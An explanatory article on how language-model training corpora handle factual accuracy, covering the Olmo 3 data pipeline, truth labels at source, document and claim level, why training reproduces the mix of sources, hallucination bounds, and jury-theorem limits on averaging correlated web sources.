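# Truth labels in language-model training data, and the limits of averaging web sources

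## Training corpora and what a truth label can mark

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a piece of text continues by training on a very large body of text, called its training corpus. Developers take most of this corpus from the public web, which mixes accurate and false statements without marking which are which. A truth label marks a website, a document or a single statement with an estimate of its accuracy.

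Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes the corpus as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The procedure is the same for true and false sentences. Post-training follows on a much smaller scale. Developers turn the predictor of web text into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers, or by rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Many assistants also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a user asks a question and answer from those documents.

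The Olmo 3 models are a good case to follow because the Allen Institute for AI has published the data and code behind every stage of their development. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put the pretraining corpus at about 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and two shorter stages that continued it, one on selected texts and one on longer texts, took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Nearly all the training text is used before post-training, so labels on web text would apply to the most data there.

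### One page on its way into a corpus

Suppose that in 2004 a parenting website published a page of advice about colds and allergies in small children. Pages like this are common. It makes about two dozen claims, meaning single statements that can be true or false, and four of them matter here.

| Claim on the invented page | Status today |
|---|---|
| Viruses cause the common cold. | True |
| Antibiotics shorten a cold. | False: antibiotics act on bacteria |
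| Parents of allergy-prone children should keep peanuts away from them until the age of three. | Outdated: American paediatricians gave this advice in 2000, and current guidelines favour early introduction |
| Zinc lozenges shorten a cold. | Disputed: trials point in different directions |

Collection starts with a web crawler, a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page it reaches. Many open corpora draw on the archives of Common Crawl, a foundation that releases a new crawl roughly every month. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Ettinger and colleagues pooled 104 of these crawls and started with 252.6 billion documents, many of them repeated copies of the same page.

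The crawler saves each page as code, including menus, advertisements and other page furniture, and extraction software has to find the main text in it. The choice of software affects how well the trained model performs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained small models on the output of three extraction methods and tested them on a set of benchmarks where 0 means guessing and 100 a perfect score. Text from two dedicated programs gave scores of 24.1 and 24.5, while the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies gave 20.7. Extraction can also remove information that helps a reader judge whether a page is true. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that existing pipelines do not keep structured details such as the publication date. Without the date 2004, nothing on the health page shows that its peanut advice is old.

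The Olmo 3 pipeline next applies simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, non-English pages, very short pages, and pages that repeat themselves or consist mostly of symbols. This leaves 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication then removes exact copies, which make up 67% of these documents, leaving 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, reduces the count to 9.8 billion, and a last pass for long repeated passages reduces it to 9.7 billion. If a dozen other websites had copied the health page word for word, the pipeline would keep one copy, the one with the latest crawl date. It would also keep a paraphrased version.

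The remaining pages go to a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents for inclusion. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish ordinary web text from instruction-and-answer data, chatbot conversations and posts from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. They sorted the corpus into 24 topics, with 20 quality bands within each. To choose the mixture of topics and sources, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts which mixture gives the best benchmark results. A page's quality score then determines how often it appears. In the example they give, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. Web pages supply 76.1% of the final tokens and academic PDFs 13.6%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%, which is too little to counterbalance the rest of the corpus.

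The health page is clear, friendly and explanatory, so it could well land in the top band and enter the corpus seven times, including what it says about antibiotics, because no step compared its claims with evidence. Olmo 3 is not unusual. Gan and colleagues compared four well-known pipelines and found that C4 and DataComp-LM do not address factual accuracy, while FineWeb and Nemotron-CC capture it only in part. Their comparison is not neutral, because they were arguing for their own pipeline, which does score accuracy. But Li and colleagues' account of DataComp-LM supports their finding about that pipeline, since none of the seven filters tried tests whether a page is right.

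### What the usual scores measure

Developers often call data "high-quality" based on scores that mostly measure properties other than accuracy.

Style is the easiest property to separate from truth, because one can change it without changing the content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles while preserving the information. They ran both versions through three classifiers that score educational value from 0 to 5. The average score rose under all three, with the smallest increase from 1.19 to 1.49, and between 5% and about 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, moved from rejection to acceptance. They acknowledge that the rewriting model must have made some errors, but errors would tend to make a page less accurate, and the scores went up. Someone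 who wants to get a falsehood into the corpus can use the same method. Placing text in a corpus to change what a model says is called data poisoning.

Educational value is closer to truth, but it is not the same thing. A page can teach its readers an error, as a clear account of how antibiotics cure colds would, and an accurate page such as a bus timetable may teach hardly anybody anything. The scores are also shaky measures of educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages by the same criteria, and people's ratings were 0.77 points lower than those of the kind of language model whose judgements train the classifiers. The pages were chosen because their scores changed most when they were rewritten, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. Developers tend to choose a classifier by its effect on benchmarks. Li and colleagues got a benchmark score of 41.0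 with a classifier that selects instruction data and simple explanations, and 35.7 with one that selects text like Wikipedia's, so they built their corpus from the 10% of pages that most resembled explanations. Some of those benchmarks test knowledge, so accuracy has an indirect influence, but the comparison did not measure the accuracy of the pages themselves.

Popularity is a poor guide too. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) merged two public lists of websites with credibility problems into a set of 2,672 domains (registered site names). Of these, 704 rank among the world's million most popular sites and 56 among the top 10,000. Links from other pages are a related signal. When Li and colleagues kept only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a score for how likely links are to lead to a page, their model scored slightly lower on benchmarks than it did without the filter (26.1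 against 27.5). This small-scale result doesn't show whether heavily linked pages are more accurate.

Agreement with other pages seems more promising, since people who look into a matter separately and reach the same answer are often right. But web pages are often not independent. *CuraWeb* (2026) started from 184.9 billion documents, and removing exact copies left 41.4 billion. Some of those copies came from repeated visits to the same page and others from republication. Twelve copies of the health page give only one opinion about antibiotics, and if the original is wrong, all twelve are wrong. Mistakes that sources share because they copied one another or relied on the same origin are called correlated errors, and deduplication catches only those copied verbatim. Repetition still carries some information, as Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which pages with more duplicates were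 weakly associated with higher quality. Truth discovery algorithms try to use agreement more carefully, by estimating which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time.

### Where a label can sit and what it can do

A truth label can attach to a source, a document or a claim, and the health page shows what each choice costs.

A source rating gives one credibility score to a whole website or publisher. Rating sources takes relatively little work, because a single judgement covers every page on a site, and many ratings already exist. *CrediBench* (2025) contains labels for 662,000 domains. Some of those labels, such as malware and phishing, concern security rather than accuracy. Loth and colleagues found that Google's register of dangerous sites flagged only two of their 2,672 domains. Labels that do concern accuracy are often in the middle of the scale. Half the domains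 in *CRED-1* are labelled "mixed", meaning they publish some factual reporting alongside biased or misleading content. The parenting site would probably get the same label, which would apply equally to its claims about viruses and its claims about antibiotics.

A label on a document narrows an error down to one page. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a public corpus from the company Essential AI, grades each document's technical correctness from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct". A fair grader might call a health page that contains an error "partially correct", which is accurate but doesn't help anyone find the error.

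Only a label on each claim can treat the four statements differently. A fact-check label is a verdict that a person or program reaches by comparing one claim with evidence. The peanut and zinc examples show that "true" and "false" would not be enough. An outdated claim needs a date, and the accurate label for a disputed claim is "open question". Gan and colleagues' pipeline goes part of the way towards assessing individual claims. It separates time-sensitive pages from those whose content does not age, scores each sentence of the accepted pages, and keeps only the better sentences. But a sentence can hold two claims ("colds come from viruses, and antibiotics shorten them"), and the scores combine accuracy with qualities such as clear expression.

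A developer can remove, reweight, tag or rewrite labeled text. If the label covers the whole health page, removing the page deletes both the antibiotics claim and the correct sentence about viruses. Reweighting keeps the text but changes how often it appears in training. The sevenfold repetition in Olmo 3 is an example, though it is based on a quality score rather than a truth label. Tagging leaves the wording alone and adds a source tag, a short piece of text that shows where the document came from or how reliable it is, such as "source reliability: low" at the top of the page. Developers hope the model learns to connect the tag with the kind of claim that follows it, and so learns what the page contains without treating it as fact.

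Rewriting demands the most, because an editor has to know the right answer as well as that something is wrong. The zinc claim has no settled answer, so an editor could at most add that trials disagree. At least one recent developer, InfiX AI, combines rewriting with removal. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes running a misinformation classifier over a pool of selected Chinese and English websites and filtering out content that is factually wrong. Where an error is correctable, a strong language model rewrites the passage. The company applies this to sites it already considers high-quality. Its general web data, where one would expect more errors, goes through rules and quality classifiers instead.

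### How many claims there are

*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* holds 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 tokens a document, which in English is some 750 words. Nobody has counted the claims in it. If one assumes 20 per document, the total is

23.6 billion × 20 = 472 billion claims.

If a person needs ten minutes to check a claim and works 2,000 hours a year, checking all 472 billion claims would take about 39 million years of work. Even a million verdicts would cover only one claim in 472,000. But claims repeat, and one verdict could serve every page that makes the same claim. If each claim appeared on a thousand pages on average, there would be 472 million different claims to check, which would take about 39,000 years, provided that software could recognise the same claim in different words. These assumptions are rough, but changing any one of them by a factor of ten still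 leaves far more work than existing fact-checkers could handle. When Loth and colleagues looked up their 2,672 dubious domains in Google's database of fact-checks, they found only 332 checked claims, and none for 2,605 of the domains.

There are fewer websites than pages to label, but still many. Common Crawl's February 2026 crawl drew on 37.1 million registered domains. The 662,000 labels in *CrediBench* would cover less than 2% of them even if every labelled domain appeared in the crawl. The share of pages covered could be larger, since big sites are more likely to have a rating.

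People can therefore label only a very small part of a corpus directly. For the rest, developers depend on easily obtained proxies, such as the name of the website, or on labels from other models. In *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, for example, a small model trained on a larger model's labels assigned all the correctness grades.

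## What a model learns from contradictory text

Suppose a training corpus contains an unlabelled page that falsely claims antibiotics shorten a cold, along with thousands of other pages on the same question, some right and some wrong. What the model learns from them depends on the cross-entropy loss, which training minimises.

### Why training reproduces the mix

At each position in the corpus, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the average as

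L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p,

where p is the distribution of text in the corpus and p̂ is the model's own distribution.

Now take the question "Do antibiotics shorten a cold?" and suppose that a share p of the pages that answer it say "no", which is correct, while the rest say "yes". If the model gives "no" a probability of q, its average loss on the answer is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

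The slope of this curve is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, which is zero only when q = p. So the loss is lowest when the model's probability for "no" equals the share of pages that say "no". With more than two possible answers, the loss exceeds its minimum by

Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)], summed over all answers a,

which is never negative and is zero only when q(a) = p(a) for every answer.

The training loss does not depend on which answer is true. If half the pages give the correct answer and half give the same wrong one, a model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 2.31, and further training on the same pages would make it less sure of the correct answer.

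### How the source enters the prediction

The pages come from different types of source, and the rules of probability let one split the prediction by type:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(s | question) × P(answer | s, question), summed over source types s.

The first factor is the share of the matching text that comes from source type s. The second is the share of that type's text that gives the answer in question. The table shows an invented example with encyclopedic pages, forums and content farms (sites that mass-produce articles to attract search traffic).

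| Source type | Right how often | Share of matching text | Contribution | Share after a change of prompt | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic pages | 95% | 20% | 0.190 | 80% | 0.760 |
| Forums | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 15% | 0.075 |
| Content farms | 20% | 30% | 0.060 | 5% | 0.010 |
| Probability of the correct answer | | | 0.500 | | 0.845 |

With the original weights, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.50, although a fifth of the text comes from sources that are nearly always right. Rewording the prompt to resemble a medical reference work could raise this to 0.845, because the wording is evidence about the source. To shift the weights that far, the wording would have to appear about 13 times as often in encyclopedic pages as in forums, and 24 times as often as on content farms. The accuracy of each source type stays the same, so the prompt adds no medical knowledge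 and only changes which part of the corpus the model imitates. Training with source tags, which a later section covers, is meant to give the model this evidence directly.

When every source has the same weight on every question, the formula makes the best-fitting model the plain average of its sources. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that answers drawn from that average can't be more accurate than the best source. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights vary with the question and shows that a model trained on two sources can beat both only if each source tends to write more about the questions it answers better than the other. The invented example doesn't meet this condition, because its doctors don't write more about colds than people who know little about them.

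These results describe an ideal learner that can fit any pattern and has unlimited data. A real model has limited capacity and carries patterns over from one question to another, so its probabilities can differ from the mix in the corpus. The formula gives the baseline for measuring these differences.

### Sampling and picking the likeliest answer

A decoding method turns a model's probabilities into an answer. Sampling draws an answer at random according to the probabilities, so a model that assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.845 will be wrong about 15 times in 100. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely answer, so in this case it would always be right. The temperature setting, T, covers the range between these two methods. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, at T = 0.5 the 0.845 becomes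 0.967, and as T approaches zero the method approaches greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding helps only if the correct answer is the most likely one. If a popular mistake has a probability of 60% and the correct answer has the other 40%, sampling gives the correct answer 40% of the time and greedy decoding never does. The outcome also depends on how the wrong answers are divided. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong pages agree, but when many wrong answers are possible, as with the date of a battle, a correct answer with a probability of only 30% can still be the most likely because the errors are scattered.

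Abreu and colleagues tested how a model learns from contradictory sources, using facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 sources, each with a fifth of the facts correct and its own random errors in the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small existing model, by training it further on text from these sources. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly. With sampling at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source.

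Zhang and colleagues found something similar in chess. A model trained on games between players rated 1000 or below played at about 1500 when it nearly always chose its highest-probability move. But a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them, a result the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data. Both experiments depend on sources making different mistakes. The next section uses the theory of voting to define this condition precisely.

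### Popular misconceptions

Some mistakes are so common that they are the most likely continuation of a question. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called these imitative falsehoods and wrote 817 questions to bring them out, including one about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They used greedy decoding and had people judge the answers. With the default prompt, the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), answered 20.4% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

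Larger models did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, truthfulness fell from 43.6% to 26.8% as size increased. Lin and colleagues argue that because training minimizes loss on the corpus, a larger model fits the corpus better, including its misconceptions. Two features of the test make the trend look steeper than it was. First, the benchmark counts "no comment" and irrelevant remarks as truthful, and small models produced more of them. The smallest GPT-3 was truthful on 37.0% of questions, but only 14.2% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 18.2% for the largest. Second, Lin and colleagues discarded many questions that the largest GPT-3 got right, which lowered its score. However, they did not filter questions on GPT-Neo/J, and when they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they usually do. Imitation of misconceptions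 in the corpus therefore probably explains a good part of the result.

The benchmark also tested whether a prompt can shift the weights. The same GPT-3 model was truthful on 12.5% of questions with a prompt that encouraged falsehoods, 20.4% with the default prompt and 58.1% with one that encouraged truthful answers. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose much less, from 10.9% to 18.2% to 21.4%. Most of the improvement from the default to the truthful prompt came from noncommittal answers, so the gain in correct information was much smaller than in the invented example above.

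*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 report from the team that created the benchmark, found that the most capable models tended to score highest. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on a new two-option version. Part of the improvement comes from post-training, but the decline in truthfulness with model size seems to have disappeared even in base models, which have only been pretrained. The report does not explain why. Larger models may have become better at recognising that a question about cracking knuckles resembles the opening of a page that debunks the myth, which would lead them to give such pages more weight. The training corpora have also changed, and the benchmark has been on the web since 2021, so newer models may have trained on it.

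The multiple-choice versions are weak evidence. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions, using only patterns in the answer options. The TruthfulQA team responded with a two-option version, but *judging by the cover* found surface clues there too, and pruning left only 476 of its 790 answer pairs. These flaws do not affect the 2021 figures above, which come from answers the models wrote themselves.

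### When right and wrong answers are equally common

Misconceptions on the web differ from correct statements in many ways, including how often they appear and who writes them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed these differences to see whether the training objective by itself favours correct answers. The main experiment used 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. Krestnikov used this corpus to train models from scratch at four sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, with four runs at each size.

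In one corpus, each wrong solution contained a random slip. For 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, where the answer is 2x + 15, a slip in the last step might give 2x + 11. In the other corpus, the errors followed a consistent false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket. That rule gives 2x + 5 here and produces the same kind of mistake on every problem of this type.

Earlier studies usually measured preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer, which Krestnikov shows is misleading. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which of 12 possible errors will appear. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error about 0.04. The correct answer wins every comparison, although the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus. Krestnikov therefore added the probabilities of the correct answer and every error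 the generator could produce, then calculated the correct answer's share of the total. A model that only matches the corpus scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

The 86-million-parameter models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer when the errors were random. The figure was 59.4% on a second corpus made with a different generator. Comparing the correct answer only with the one error in the corpus would have suggested a much stronger preference, because the correct answer had 77.6% of the probability in that comparison and ranked higher in 87.4% of pairs. The three smaller sizes scored below 50% on the main corpus, partly because small models spread probability over answers that never occurred in training. On the second corpus, the correct answer had the advantage in models with 12 million parameters or more.

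The correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any model size. Its share at 86 million parameters was 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The result also held for ordinary prose. In a corpus of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half the training text had its names replaced by a fixed scheme, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models ranked the true paragraph above the altered one in 46% to 49% of cases.

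Krestnikov then trained larger models of a more recent design, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems that were not in the training data. These runs added a third kind of error, in which the wrong solution shifts a product by one of ten fixed amounts, depending on the last digit of a number in the problem. The model can learn this pattern, even though the errors vary from problem to problem. The table gives the correct answer's share of the probability, in per cent, for solutions of equal length.

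| Wrong half of the corpus | 418 million | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 56.8 | 55.5 | 56.6 |
| One consistent false rule | 50.2 | 49.5 | 49.3 |
| Errors that a digit in the problem predicts | 44.7 | 43.8 | 43.7 |
| None (the whole corpus is correct) | 97.9 | 98.1 | 99.0 |

Model size made little difference over this range. The third row is the hardest to interpret, because a share below 50% could mean that the model moved towards the false system, or that it became less sure of the correct answer and spread its probability over other errors. Another of Krestnikov's comparisons supports the second reading. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the false answer that the pattern selects. Model design may also matter, since an older design with 413 million parameters scored just 51.2% against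 random errors.

When correct and incorrect solutions appear in unequal numbers and the errors are consistent, models usually favor the more frequent answer. In the smallest models, a false rule that supplied 60% of the solutions ranked above the correct answer in 72% of pairs, and one that supplied 80% did so in 90%. These percentages show only which answer ranked higher, so they can make a small lead in probability look large. Random errors have a weaker effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the corpus would assign the correct answer a probability of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter models assigned it 36.1%. Because the remaining probability is split among different errors, the correct answer can still be the most likely.

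In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov explained the preference for correct answers by compression. A correct rule is a short description of many answers, while random errors have to be memorised one by one, so a model that learns to predict text efficiently should favour the rule. Better measurements did not show the preference growing as the false system became more complex. Replacing one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the correct answer's win rate from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%. Making a single false rule longer, from one stored constant to 64, did not raise the share either. Krestnikov withdrew the claims that models favour truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe, that the preference exists at every model size, and that consistent errors have an advantage over correct answers. The apparent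 advantage of consistent errors came from their shorter solutions. The title still refers to compression, but Krestnikov now presents it as the motivation for the experiments.

The one exception among the consistent rules was a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. It lost to the correct answer, which scored 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter models. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The evidence all comes from one author, mostly from formal mathematics, and from models far smaller than those in commercial use. It fits the mixture formula closely, with a modest correction in favour of truth when errors are unpredictable. That correction would help little with the antibiotics claim, because every page that makes the claim gives the same wrong answer.

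### Style as a clue to reliability

Krestnikov kept the format the same for right and wrong answers, but on the web, style often indicates the kind of source. An earlier experiment on older models suggests that they learn this association. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. They wrote a second biography for each person in which all five facts were different, put the two versions into different styles, and fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on both in equal amounts. Then they compared the probabilities the model gave to short statements of the conflicting facts. Their preference score is the percentage of comparisons in which the statement from the first style got the higher probability, so 50 means no preference.

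Newspaper style scored 63.9 against novels and 60.7 against social media. Scientific reports scored 61.8 against novels and 59.1 against social media, and were level with newspapers. Text with correct spelling scored 59.5 against text with errors. The scores varied widely by type of fact. Against novels, newspaper style scored 80.1 for birth dates and 55.0 for employers. When the test statements were in the style of a novel, the score for birth dates fell to 57.0, but the average over all five facts hardly changed (64.8), so the model was not just matching the style of the test statements. Three other models, two of them Chinese, also favoured newspapers over social media, with scores from 57.2 to 77.3. Within one model family, the preference grew with model size.

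Li, Cao and colleagues suspected that a model learns to favour features of text that tends to agree with the rest of its data. To test this, they began each biography with the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, they added further biographies in a neutral style, most of which supported the first group's facts. For the others, the model saw only one biography from each group. It still came to favour the first group's facts about these people, and the preference grew as the supporting evidence became more one-sided. When the added biographies supported both groups equally, the preference score stayed near 50.

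The same method changed the model's existing preferences. Balanced evidence removed its preference for newspapers over novels, and evidence that favoured novels by nine to one reversed it. When the newspaper's name came at the end of the biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups, which is relevant to where to put a source tag.

So a model can learn which sources to favour without any labels, but it learns this from agreement between sources rather than from their accuracy. If most pages in a corpus repeat a myth, the model would favour the sources that repeat it. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to pretraining, because the experiment used fine-tuning on synthetic biographies.

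*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) later found a similar pattern in 13 open models given conflicting documents in the prompt, as happens with retrieval. The models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse the preference. This suggests the same susceptibility to repetition, but does not replicate the training result, because the conflict was in the prompt.

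*Personas as a way to model truthfulness in language models* (Joshi et al., 2024) proposes a more general explanation. It hypothesizes that a model groups together the kinds of writers who tend to be accurate, such as encyclopedists and scientists, and learns a "truthful persona" from what their writing has in common. A prompt that suggests this persona would then improve answers even on topics those writers never covered. In terms of the mixture formula, the model learns a source type broader than any one website. The experiment with invented newspapers showed a similar effect on a small scale, when the model applied what it had learned about a source to new people. Krestnikov's results suggest that a persona can form only if some feature distinguishes accurate writers from inaccurate ones. When format and style were identical, the model learned consistent errors about as well as correct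 answers.

### Errors from a wholly true corpus

Models can give false answers even without contradictory training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well will produce some hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, even if every statement in its corpus is true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday.

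The proof uses an old statistical result: the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be one that the sample does not contain. If a fifth of the facts in the corpus appear only once, about a fifth of the facts in new text will be new to the model. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has never seen. But it can't tell which of these are true, and nearly all the possibilities are false. A person has one birthday, and there are 364 wrong dates for it. Almost all of the reserved probability therefore goes to falsehoods:

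hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small correction terms.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. They expect a base model trained on it to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The bound does not apply to facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books, or to facts that follow from rules, as in arithmetic. Models also get these facts wrong, but for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

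Perfect truth labels would let a developer remove the antibiotics claim and every other error that a model might copy, but they would not help the model learn the birthday of somebody whose obituary appears once in the corpus. That page is already correct, and there is too little text about the person. Kalai and colleagues treat copied mistakes as a separate cause of errors and expect them to raise the error rate further.

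Their 2025 paper extends the argument to other kinds of error by comparing the writing of text with the easier task of judging it. Suppose a test set is half valid statements and half random errors, and one uses the model as a judge by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They prove that

error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ,

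where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures miscalibration. If the model misjudges 10% of the statements, errors vastly outnumber valid statements, and calibration is good, then at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong.

The cause of the misjudgements does not matter. With birthdays, the data contain no pattern to learn. In other cases, the model is too simple. For example, a program that looks only at the previous two words can't determine whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", so it will be wrong at least half the time on a balanced set of such sentences.

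Training tends to calibrate a model by bringing δ close to zero, because if δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss. A model can avoid hallucinations by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict web text very badly. They therefore call hallucinations inevitable only for base models. Post-training can move a model away from predicting text and towards saying "I don't know", provided that developers reward it for abstaining. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

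## When combining sources finds the truth and when it fails

If a model always gives its most likely answer, that answer is close to the result of a weighted vote among the pages in its corpus, with the weights given by the mixture formula. Mathematicians have studied such votes since the eighteenth century and have shown which properties of the sources determine whether the winning answer is true.

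### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analysed a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his result. Each voter must have the same probability of being right, and that probability must be greater than one half. The voters must also be independent, so that learning that one is right gives no information about whether the others are. If both conditions hold, the majority's probability of being right increases as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

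For n voters, that probability is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. Take 11 independent websites that say whether antibiotics shorten a cold, each with a 60% chance of being right. At least six of them will be right about 75% of the time, and with 101 such websites the majority is right about 98% of the time. The same arithmetic works in reverse. If each site has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2%.

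Copying breaks the second condition. Suppose seven of the 11 sites carry the same page, which is right 60% of the time. Those seven are a majority, so the four independent sites can't change the outcome, and the vote is right 60% of the time. Smaller groups of copies also reduce the vote's accuracy. The vote is right about 62% of the time with five copies and about 70% with three.

Sources can also depend on one another without copying, because the same evidence, textbook or training misled their writers. Suppose each source is right 70% of the time on three quarters of all questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where a popular myth misleads people. Its overall accuracy is still 60%. As the number of sources grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the first group and wrong on the second, so its accuracy approaches 75%. A million such sources do no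 better than 11 fully independent ones with the same 60% accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such dependence as usual, since voters nearly always share some evidence, and concludes that a large group can at best match the quality of that evidence.

The theorem also assumes that all voters are equally good. If one source is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and all three are independent, their majority is right only 79% of the time. Anyone who knew which source was best would do better to rely on it alone.

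### The effective number of sources

Correlation measures how far errors go together. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for perfect copies. If n sources have errors of the same typical size and every pair has the same correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n when each source has variance σ². Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives the result. With ρ = 0.3, 100 sources count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3, and no number of further sources can raise the figure above 1/0.3, or 3.33. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, made the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

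*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine language models that judged the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

The formula describes the precision of an average, and a majority vote can be less accurate than the formula implies. In the example with seven copies, 21 of the 55 pairs of sites are perfectly correlated and the rest are independent, so the average correlation is 0.38 and the effective number of sites is 2.3. But the majority vote is exactly as accurate as one site, because the seven copies always outvote the other four sites.

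### Averaging numbers

For numerical estimates, the error has two parts. Bias is the amount by which the sources are too high or too low on average, and variance measures how much they scatter around their own average. If the sources share a bias b, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/n_eff.

Adding more independent sources shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose every website that reports a town's population relies on a register that is 4,000 too high, and each adds its own unrelated error with a standard deviation of 6,000. A single site has a typical error of √(4,000² + 6,000²), or about 7,200. Averaging 100 sites reduces this to about 4,040, but adding more sites can't bring it below 4,000. If the sites relied on different registers, some too high and some too low, part of the bias would cancel.

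An average can also be a figure that no source supports. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, compared financial websites and found a figure that most sites gave as 76 million and one gave as 76 billion. If nine sites give the first figure and one gives the second, the average is about 7.7 billion, which is about 100 times too high. The median and the most common value are both 76 million. But neither helps if the sources report different things. Li, Dong and colleagues also found that most flight websites gave the time a plane left the gate as its departure time, while others gave the take-off time. If a plane left the gate at 6:15 and took off at 6:35, the average is 6:25, when the plane was taxiing.

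### Counting votes on real websites

The same researchers tested plain voting on 55 websites with stock data and 38 with flight data, all collected in 2011. The most common value was correct for 90.8% of the stock items and 86.4% of the flight items. They checked the flight items against the airlines' websites. For stocks, they used a vote among five well-known financial sites as the correct answer, so the 90.8% partly measures agreement with those five.

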